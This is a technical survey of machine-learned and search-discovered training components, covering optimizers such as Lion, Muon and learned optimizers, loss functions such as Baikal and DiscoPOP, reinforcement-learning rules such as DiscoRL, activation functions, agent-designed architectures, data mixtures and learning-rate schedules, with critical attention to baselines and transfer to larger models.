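Wen, Hall and colleagues later tuned Lion and AdamW equally on language models (*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, 2025). Lion needed at most 5% more training text than AdamW to reach the same loss, and sometimes less, but its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion's main benefit for language models is therefore the memory it saves.

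*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that reached a similar formula. The best optimizer it found also applies the sign function but keeps some of Adam's averaging. The search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, so the formulas may be similar partly because such rules suit short runs.

### Muon, designed by hand

Humans designed Muon, the most prominent new optimizer since Lion. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Lion and Adam treat each weight separately, but most weights in a language model belong to matrices, and Muon treats each matrix as a whole. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions more than others. Muon takes the running average of a matrix's gradients, keeps its directions and makes all the stretches roughly equal. Directions that are weak in the average therefore get a larger share of the update. Lion's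 sign operation does the same to single numbers, keeping the direction and discarding the size.

Computing the stretches exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a polynomial that pushes them all towards 1. The classic example is 1.5x − 0.5x³. Applying it repeatedly to a stretch of 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Applying it to a whole matrix takes only matrix multiplications and additions, which GPUs do quickly. Muon uses a longer polynomial and applies it five times. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), mathematicians have since worked out the best coefficients for each repetition, and these are now part of Muon.

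The search that produced Lion was unlikely to find an optimizer that works on whole matrices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that starting from familiar optimizers biased the search towards similar ones, and that it lacked the functions needed for advanced methods such as Shampoo, an earlier optimizer of this kind.

### Equal tuning and larger models

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Muon, on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned every setting of every optimizer in turn until no change helped, then predicted the best settings for the largest. They defined an optimizer's speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used.

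Several papers had claimed that their optimizers were twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only AdamW's learning rate could double its speed in a widely copied training recipe, so a poorly tuned baseline could explain such a claim. No optimizer they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The fastest all worked on whole matrices, and Wen and colleagues note that the AlgoPerf competition also found matrix-based optimizers faster than AdamW.

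Muon's speed-up shrank as the models grew, from about 1.3–1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where NAdamW did about as well. At that size, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten language tests, compared with 67.15% for the one trained with AdamW. These speed-ups are based on the amount of training text used, not on training time. Matrix-based optimizers can add up to about 10% to the time per step, which would cancel a speed-up of 1.1 times, although NVIDIA reports only a very small slowdown with Muon on its own hardware.

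Wen and colleagues extrapolate that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a standard amount of text. Developers have nevertheless used it for much larger models. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, and DeepSeek released a model trained with Muon in 2026. Their choice is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, but it doesn't measure how much Muon saves. The ranking also depends on the amount of data, and other matrix-based optimizers overtook Muon on some models trained on at least eight times the standard amount of text.

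### Learned optimizers on a small budget

Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2, a learned optimizer, in 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. It still stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than its training tasks, while VeLO failed at that size. Celo2 learns less of the optimization process than VeLO does, because it always rescales its parameter updates to a standard size and users choose the learning rate.

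Celo2 also borrows Muon's orthogonalization step, which makes each update matrix stretch all directions by about the same amount. One version, tested on a language model with 124 million parameters, differed from Muon only in replacing the running average with a learned update. Its final loss was 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned update gave almost no improvement. Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while Adam stores three.

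Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, went further and trained an optimizer in 0.87 GPU-hours. Theirs doesn't compute a separate change for each weight. It stores averages of the gradients from different periods and predicts how much of each to use for a whole group of weights. They compared it with other optimizers on 12 small tasks:

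| Optimizer | Average gain over Adam with default settings |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | 5.3% |
| VeLO | 4.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum, tuned for each task | 3.7% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | 2.9% |
| Celo2 | −6.0% |

In these results, a learned optimizer can save tuning time. On an image task, tuning AdamW took 7.5 GPU-hours, more than eight times as long as training the learned optimizer, though tuned AdamW was more accurate (33.5% against 31.2%). There is less evidence for larger models. On a language model with 110 million parameters, the learned optimizer and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.41, about twice the loss on a much smaller model of the same type. Neither seems to have trained the larger model well, so the tie is weak evidence of how they compare at that size.

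*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also reports that optimizers trained with little compute transfer to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. It describes a promising solution, which is to add known rules, such as μP, for adjusting a model's training settings to its size. This could work even when little compute is available to train the optimizer. The paper describes large-scale training of the optimizer as crucial for making it work on a wider range of tasks, but such training would bring back some of VeLO's compute requirements.

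### Optimizers written by language-model agents

In 2026, several groups used language models to search for new optimizers. *CliffSearch* started from Muon, Adam and AdamW and evolved eight programs at a time for three generations. In one setting, the original Adam still scored best at the end. *OPTScientist* limited its agents to a small language for describing optimizers, so that a compiler could reject many faulty candidates before training. Its best discovery, RS-MR, beat Muon in the researchers' own benchmark and used only slightly more memory.

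A public contest provides a stronger baseline because people have already competed to improve it. In the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that coding agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The rules also let entrants change the model's starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and other settings, so the agent's improvement doesn't necessarily come from a new update formula.

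*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the optimizer's code while a model is training. The agent monitors the loss and the gradients, and it can apply different rules to different parts of the model. On image and language tasks with no tuned recipe, it matched or beat the best standard recipe. The agent writes each optimizer for a single run, whereas Lion is meant to work unchanged on new models.

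## Discovered loss functions and reinforcement learning rules

A loss function turns a network's output and the right answer into a single number, and the optimizer adjusts the network to lower that number. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which equals −ln y when the network gives the correct class a probability of y. The loss keeps falling as that probability rises, from 0.69 at 50% to 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps pushing the network towards certainty.

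A different formula would change what the network learns. The squared error (1 − y)² also falls to zero as y approaches 1, but it is less steep for bad mistakes. At y = 0.01, its slope is about −2, compared with −100 for cross-entropy, so this example affects the weights about fifty times as strongly with cross-entropy. The stronger effect helps if the example is hard but does harm if it is mislabelled.

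### A loss that discourages certainty

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, used genetic programming to search for a better formula. Their candidates combined the correct label x and the predicted probability y using arithmetic, logarithms, squares and square roots. To score each one, they trained a small network for 2,000 steps on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and measured its accuracy on other images. The most notable formula, which they named Baikal because its graph resembles the bed of the Siberian lake, is:

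loss = −(1/n) × Σ (log yᵢ − xᵢ/yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n classes, and xᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm only for the correct class, while Baikal takes it for every class, so the loss rises when any probability gets close to zero. Baikal's other term adds 1/y for the correct class, which heavily penalizes a low probability for that class.

With two classes, the loss is proportional to −log y − log(1 − y) + 1/y, where y is the probability of the correct class. The loss is lowest when 2y² = 1, or y ≈ 0.71, so a network that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 has a higher loss than one that assigns it 0.71. With ten digits, the loss is lowest when the correct digit has a probability of about 0.32 and each of the others about 0.08. The correct digit still has the highest probability, so the classification is correct.

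Gonzalez and Miikkulainen think Baikal works because it reduces overfitting, since a network can't lower its loss by becoming certain about every training image. In support of this, Baikal's advantage over cross-entropy grew as they reduced the number of training images. With the full training set and 20,000 steps, the average error was 1.01% with cross-entropy and 0.67% with Baikal. Tuning the formula's coefficients reduced Baikal's error to 0.53%.

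Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that the search had not used, especially in short training runs. However, both losses used the same learning rate on each dataset. Baikal is much steeper when the network is badly wrong (about eleven times as steep at y = 0.1 with two classes), so tuning the learning rate for cross-entropy might have reduced the gap. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes later searches that saved time by rejecting poor formulas early, and criticizes some of the methods as useful only for a narrow range of tasks.

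### Learning from preferences

Developers also train language models on pairs of replies in which a person has marked one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for this, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model:

ρ = log(new/old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new/old probability of the rejected reply)

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

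If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss falls as ρ rises. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

DPO's logarithm follows from a particular theory of how people choose, but other functions of βρ also work. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 search for such a function. They gave it several known losses with their scores, and it wrote code for a new one. If the code passed some basic tests, they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model and scored the model on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in short conversations. They then gave GPT-4 the score, and it proposed another loss. They tested about 100 losses this way, all with β = 0.05.

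They named their preferred discovery DiscoPOP. Writing z for βρ, it is:

loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−z)) + s × e^(−z), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−z/0.05))

The weight s blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. It is near 0 when the model has moved towards the rejected reply, near 1 when it has moved towards the preferred reply, and exactly one half at the start of training, when z is 0. The switch between the two losses creates a bump:

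| z | −0.5 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| DiscoPOP | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The DiscoPOP loss rises from a shallow minimum at about z = −0.12 to a peak at z = 0.07, so at z = 0 its gradient initially pushes the model towards the rejected reply. Beyond the peak, it pushes towards the preferred one. Few people would design a loss like this. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump might help by adding randomness or by changing which examples matter as training proceeds, but did not test either explanation.

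When the researchers trained a small model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it wrote mostly negative ones, and they suspect that it got stuck in the valley. With β at 2.5 or more, training collapsed. The search had tried only β = 0.05.

### Choosing a loss after the search

The scores from the search were a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Lu and colleagues tested the discovered losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 itself:

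| Loss | MT-Bench, used in the search | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.89 | 11.2% |
| DBAQL | 7.98 | 10.7% |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 14.1% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 13.2% |

DBAQL, the best loss in the search, did slightly worse than DPO on the new test. DiscoPOP had ranked only sixth of the seven discovered losses the researchers list. They chose it partly for its results on the new tasks, so those tasks don't test it independently. The win rates have standard errors of about one percentage point, and a second model trained with DPO scored 12.0%. DiscoPOP did about as well as DPO at summarizing forum posts, winning 87.6% of comparisons against summaries that people had preferred, while DPO won 88.3%.

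*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) tests transfer more directly by learning a loss on simulated robots and then using it to train language models. The learned loss changes a different part of the formula than DiscoPOP does, so the two discoveries could be combined.

### Learning the rule that trains an agent

In reinforcement learning, the agent's policy is the network that gives each possible action a probability. A hand-written rule normally specifies how experience changes the policy. Many such rules rely on a value function, which predicts future reward. Suppose an agent expects 10 more points, takes an action that earns 1 point, and then expects 12 more. Temporal-difference learning moves the first prediction from 10 towards 1 + 12 = 13. DQN, a well-known method for playing Atari games, learns this way.

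People invented both the value function and this way of updating it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to replace both. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), determines what an agent predicts and how it learns from the predictions. Training used two nested loops, as for learned optimizers, with the agents' reward as the score, and it produced an alternative to the value function. LPG's training used only toy environments, but agents that learned with it also made some progress on Atari games.

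Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for loss functions that people could read. Their evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from scratch. It also found two losses, starting from DQN, that worked on control tasks and Atari games not used in the search. These two losses resembled recent human-designed methods that stop agents from overestimating future rewards. According to Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, good losses appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days on ordinary processors. The search needed little computing power because the training tasks were simple.

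*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a more cautious search, limited to rules that a mathematical framework guarantees to be sound. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly a rule learns, so the search is still needed to identify the fast ones. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers rarely compared these approaches with one another.

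### DiscoRL

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, is a much larger successor to LPG from Google DeepMind. Its learning rule is a "meta-network". Each agent outputs a policy and a list of extra numbers that have no fixed meaning at first. The meta-network reads the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces targets for both the policy and the extra numbers. The agent's weights then change so that its outputs move closer to the targets.

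At first the meta-network's weights were random, so its targets were useless. To improve them, the researchers trained many agents at once, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The targets changed each agent's weights, which changed its later actions and rewards. The researchers differentiated through this chain to calculate how a small change to the meta-network would affect the rewards. They averaged the results over the agents, adjusted the meta-network, and repeated the process. After discovery, they froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

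Nobody had specified what the extra numbers should mean, but in the finished rule they carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes* (2026), a blog summary of the study, gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. On the usual scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. The figure is the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of extreme games. The test used new agents but the same games used to discover the rule, so the score doesn't measure transfer to new games.

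Disco57 also beat or came close to the best existing methods on two benchmarks that were not used to discover it, ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Oh and colleagues then added both benchmarks to the discovery environments to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report good results even when the observations and actions were very different from those in discovery, and when the agents were much larger. The rules also improved as the number and variety of discovery environments grew.

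Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. That is about 170 core-months, a small fraction of what the learned optimizer VeLO took. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Using a finished rule doesn't require repeating this computation.

### Disco103 on smaller and shared tasks

Oh and colleagues released Disco103, which let others try it under different conditions. Gaspard trained five small agents per game with each of several methods, for 4 million steps each, far fewer than in the original Atari tests. The Atari agents read the game console's memory instead of the screen. Higher average scores are better:

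| Task | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN | Untrained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 | −499 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 | −185 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 | 150 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 | 161 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 | 75 |

DQN, a method from 2015, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. On Breakout, Disco103 scored barely higher than a meta-network with random weights, although Breakout is one of the games on which it was discovered. Scores varied widely between agents, and Disco103 may need images, larger networks or longer training. Even so, its strong results evidently depend on more than the choice of game.

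Gaspard used DiscoRL's method and about 616 GPU-hours to train a new rule, GREMLIN. Random neural networks determined how each of its 16 training games behaved and largely determined how each gave rewards. On four new games of the same kind, GREMLIN achieved 96% of DQN's improvement over random play. On six human-designed games, it beat the untrained rule every time but always lost to DQN. One explanation is that the generated games reward nearly every step and end after 128 steps, while Acrobot, one of the human-designed games, requires an agent to build up momentum before it gets any benefit.

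*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applied Disco103 to agents whose teammates were also learning, a situation absent from the environments used to discover it. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, scored 18.5 with their training partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with the unfamiliar partners. However, team scores could be misleading. In a short navigation experiment, a team trained with Disco103 improved by 1.07 points, but the trained agent and the untrained version of its partner scored 0.12 points below the team's starting score.

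### Rules written by language models

Language models can also write learning rules as ordinary code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), the researchers banned standard mechanisms, such as value functions updated by temporal differences, to encourage unfamiliar ideas. They scored each candidate rule by training 25 agents, five on each of five simple tasks. One search of ten generations took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

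The best rule learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. Of five tasks not used in the search, it beat the standard methods on one, tied on one, and lost to the best of them on three. It scored 248 on Swimmer, where the best standard method scored 95, but 1,604 on Walker2d, where the best standard method scored 4,595. These are peak scores after tuning the rule's settings, and many agents got worse later in training. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the discovered rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

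Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, searched for a better way to train language models to solve mathematics problems. They started from GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, it scores +2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

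Language-model agents proposed 63 variants, and the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each one. The best variant scaled rewards by a theoretical measure of their spread instead of the spread measured in the group, so that rare successes count for more. It also excluded incorrectly formatted answers from the group's statistics. A weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.8 to 52.5.

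About 70% of that gain in the weighted average came from five problems on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition. The share of its problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or from 8 problems to 13. The search also used the same weighted average to choose among the variants, so some of the gain may be luck. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether the changes help with other subjects or models.

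A fairer test keeps the final tasks hidden until the search has ended. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this. An agent writes one or more parts of a training program, such as the loss function, and can test them on some datasets. The benchmark then scores the result on datasets the agent has not seen.

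The researchers tested three open-weight models, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Only 52% to 66% of the models' attempts produced working programs, and some failed because the code only worked with the dimensions of the datasets used in the search. By the benchmark's Elo ratings, the standard human-designed program would beat the best of the three models about 64% of the time on the search datasets and 70% on the hidden ones. The discovered algorithms were therefore partly tailored to the search datasets.

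More varied experience reduced the problem, as it had for DiscoRL. Goldie and colleagues had another language model rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times, using results from either a single task or 30 different ones. The instructions based on 30 tasks led to algorithms that did better on hidden datasets, even in areas of machine learning that weren't used in the rewriting, though the improvement there was less than half as large as in the familiar areas.

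## Network components and training recipes found by search

Researchers have also used search to choose parts of the network, the text it trains on, and its training schedule. A full-size language model can take months to train, so nearly all of these searches score candidates on small models. The gains matter in practice only if they also appear in larger models.

### From Swish to SwiGLU

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer can't. For example, doubling a number in one layer and tripling it in the next is the same as multiplying it by six in one layer. An activation function between the layers removes this limit. For years the usual choice was ReLU, or max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),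 which linear layers alone can't do.

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, looked for a replacement. They built candidates from units that apply a simple function, such as a square or a sine, to each of two inputs and then combine the results. They tried every formula in the small search spaces and used reinforcement learning in the large ones, which held about 10¹² formulas. To score a candidate, they trained a small image classifier with it for 10,000 steps. Complicated formulas consistently did worse than simple ones, and the researchers' preferred discovery, Swish, is short:

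Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

With β = 1, Swish is close to x for large positive inputs (4.97 at x = 5) and close to zero for large negative ones (−0.03 at x = −5), but it dips to −0.28 in between.

Ramachandran and colleagues put eight discovered functions into three larger networks. Only two of them, including Swish, matched or beat ReLU on all three. The worst reached 52.8% accuracy on one test where ReLU reached 74.2%. On ImageNet, Swish raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in a small network for mobile phones and by 0.6 in a much larger one.

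*Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function found by automated search. With β = 1, Swish is identical to a function that Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning. The search had therefore rediscovered a human idea, and tests showed that it was useful well beyond reinforcement learning.

Swish reached language models as part of a larger unit. Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers that process each position in the text separately. In 2020, Noam Shazeer proposed a feed-forward layer that multiplies its input by two weight matrices, applies Swish to one result, and uses it to scale the other:

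SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Vx) ⊙ Ux

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, about two million times as many as the classifier used to test Swish during the search. Swish deserves only part of the credit for SwiGLU, because Shazeer designed the gate by hand and a version with GELU, a similar activation function from 2016, did about as well.

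### Primer's two useful changes

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a better version of the whole block that a transformer repeats. Its candidates were programs made from basic operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. The search started from copies of the transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training.

The evaluator allotted every candidate the same amount of computing for training, then measured how well it predicted text. A change that slowed each training step could still score higher if the model learned enough more per step. Stopping weak candidates early cut the average computing time from 24 TPU-hours per candidate to about 1.1, for a total of roughly 28,000 TPU-hours across 25,000 candidates.

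The winning program included some useless steps, such as multiplying certain values by −1.12. Two changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of ReLU, and the other adds a short convolution to attention, mixing each position's values with those at the two positions before it. A third change, a much wider feed-forward layer, helped a lot at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so the researchers left it out of later tests.

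The best-known claim for Primer is that it needs 4.2 times less computing than T5, an earlier Google transformer. The researchers also trained a version of T5 with hand-designed improvements, including SwiGLU. These are the TPU-hours that models with 537 million parameters took to reach two levels of perplexity, a measure of prediction error:

| Perplexity reached | Original T5 | Improved T5 | Primer |
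|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The hand-designed changes alone give a 3.4-fold saving at the first level. Primer improves on them by a factor of only 1.2 there, and by 2 at the second level. As So and colleagues acknowledge, anyone can inflate such a ratio by continuing to train the baseline after it has mostly stopped improving.

At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed a third as much computing as a transformer with GELU to reach the same performance, but the researchers did not run the improved baseline at that size. Nvidia later used squared ReLU in Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. This is good evidence that squared ReLU works at scale, but it doesn't show how much computing the function saves there.

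### Activation functions from AlphaEvolve

The search that found Swish could only combine functions from a fixed list. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) let AlphaEvolve write any Python function within a compute limit. They scored each function by training tiny networks on synthetic formulas and measuring the error on inputs outside the training range. For example, a network might be trained on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and tested on inputs between 0.5 and 1.

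Starting from ReLU, the search soon rediscovered Swish and GELU, then combined familiar functions with wave-like terms. Later it produced functions whose output depends on a whole batch of examples. These scored very well by exploiting the statistics of the synthetic data, but most of them failed elsewhere. The "turbulent" function had an error of 0.030 on the synthetic tests, compared with 0.093 for ReLU, but its accuracy on ImageNet was 61.0%, compared with 73.5% for ReLU.

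The best function overall came from an earlier stage of the search:

GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx))

The activation function scored 0.887 on a benchmark in which networks carry out classic algorithms on larger inputs than they trained on, compared with 0.874 for GELU and 0.862 for ReLU. It reached 73.9% on ImageNet, slightly below GELU's 74.5%. An earlier study, *Evolutionary Optimization of Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2020), also found that evolved functions do best on the task they evolved for.

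### Architectures designed by agents

Ordinary attention compares each position in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so the work only doubles when the length does. Nobody knows the best way to update that memory, so automated search is often used to look for better update rules.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system of language models that propose changes to a linear-attention design called DeltaNet, write the code and analyse the results. The system tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 passed the first comparison with DeltaNet. The researchers retested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and judged 105 to be state of the art at that size by their own comparison. They then trained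 five designs with 1.3 billion parameters.

The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. The five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests used to guide the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones.

The paper, originally titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, claimed to establish a scaling law for scientific discovery. Critics objected that a straight line on one graph is not a law, and that part of each design's score (a third, by the published formula) was a language model's rating. They also suspected that the best designs' small leads came from random variation. The results at 1.3 billion parameters give this suspicion some support. Gated DeltaNet, which its designers meant as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower on average, mostly because of a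 6.6-point drop on one test. A change that large on one test moves the average by about half of the best design's gain.

The five designs were also slower to train than DeltaNet, processing 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second, and they used 42% to 99% more memory. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the time the new designs took.

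Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, made a fairer comparison. They gave every design the same amount of computation, so designs that needed more per token were trained on less text, and they rejected any that took at least 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline. Sixteen agents running on GPT-6 Astra, each with a different scientific background in its instructions, could make 80 proposals in total. The researchers trained 63 of the proposed designs at 150 million parameters and then scaled up the best one, which adds a vector of general context to the baseline's memory. After a wrong prediction, this design corrects the vector before the rest of the memory.

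| Test | Baseline, 150M | New design, 150M | Baseline, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

The new design still led overall at the larger size, but its advantage came mainly from a different ability. Its lead in finding facts shrank from four points to less than half a point, while on common-sense questions it went from slightly behind to almost two points ahead. Part of the common-sense lead reflects a weak baseline, since an older version of the baseline scored 53.73%.

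Agents may also do better when they hand over to conventional search. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that a language model found a strong architecture quickly and then stalled. Switching to conventional search among variations of that architecture worked better than asking the model for more proposals. The tasks were small or medium-sized, and the conventional search gave a significant gain on only three of the six that the researchers repeated.

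### Why one model size is not enough

A design can win on small models and lose on large ones. Suppose C is the training compute, measured in multiples of the smallest test run, and two designs have these losses:

- Old design: 2.00 + 1.50 × C^(−0.15)
- New design: 2.05 + 1.40 × C^(−0.15)

At C = 1, the new design scores 3.45 and the old one 3.50, where lower is better. The two are level at about C = 100, and at C = 10,000 the new design is slightly worse, at 2.40 against 2.38. A researcher who ran only one small comparison would therefore choose the wrong design for large runs, while several runs of different sizes would show the new design's lead shrinking as C grows.

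*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public standard based on this idea. Researchers train the old and new designs at five compute budgets, the largest 100 times the smallest, and fit a curve of this form to each design's results. Designs that pass then get a longer test with a billion parameters and about 160 billion tokens. The five-budget comparison would still miss a crossing far beyond the largest run.

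### Choosing the data mixture

A language model's training text comes from many sources, such as web pages, books and code, and the share from each makes up the data mixture. Developers used to set these shares by judgment or by training a few models and comparing them.

Suppose there are only two sources, web pages and code. Three small models, trained with 10%, 30% and 50% code, finish with losses of 3.045, 3.005 and 3.125 on a text sample that matters to the developer. If p is the share of code, one parabola passes through all three points:

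loss = 3 + 2(p − 0.25)²

It predicts the lowest loss at 25% code, a mixture none of the three runs used. The developer then trains the large model with 25% code.

RegMix, which Qian Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses small models to choose how to mix many sources of training data. They trained 512 models with a million parameters each on different random mixtures, fitted a regression to the results, and used it to predict the loss from many other mixtures. They then trained a billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, and it beat 64 models of the same size trained on other mixtures.

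DoReMi, which Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced a year earlier, adjusts the mixture during one small training run. It first trains a small reference model on an ordinary mixture, then trains a second small model while continually comparing the two models' losses. If the second model's loss is 3.4 on books and 1.6 on code, and the reference model's is 3.0 and 1.5, the second model has more left to learn about books (0.4) than about code (0.1), so DoReMi raises the share of books. It uses the difference in loss because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains on it.

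The average shares over this run become the data mixture for the large model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with shares from a 280-million-parameter model took 2.6 times fewer steps to reach the accuracy obtained with the default mixture. The RegMix paper reports that its method matches or beats DoReMi with about a tenth of the computing.

RegMix relies on the ranking of mixtures staying the same as models grow. Feiyang Kang and colleagues challenged this in *AutoScale* (2024), finding that some mixtures that did well at small scale lost their advantage at larger scale. A source with little text might, for example, help a small model a great deal and then run out of new material. Jiasheng Ye and colleagues, in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024), dealt with the problem by also fitting curves for model size and training length. A billion-parameter model trained on their mixture did as well as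 one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

Nvidia's CLIMB (2025) groups documents by meaning rather than by source. It then alternates between training small models on promising mixtures of these groups and updating its predictions of how well mixtures will perform.

### Learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule changes the size of the optimizer's steps during training. A common one raises the learning rate over a short period (the warmup), holds it steady, and then lowers it towards zero at the end (the decay, or warmdown). Large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting the lowest point of the loss, so much of the final improvement comes only when the steps shrink.

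Learning-rate schedules are hard to search for because lowering the rate usually reduces the loss at once, even when the model would do better in the end with larger steps for longer. Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains many models side by side. It periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best and slightly changes the copies' settings, so the history of settings behind the final winner is a discovered schedule. Because this kind of search picks winners in mid-training, it tends to lower the rate too soon. The same effect can distort comparisons between architectures. Wang and colleagues compare models only after the schedule has finished, because rankings can reverse while the learning rate falls.

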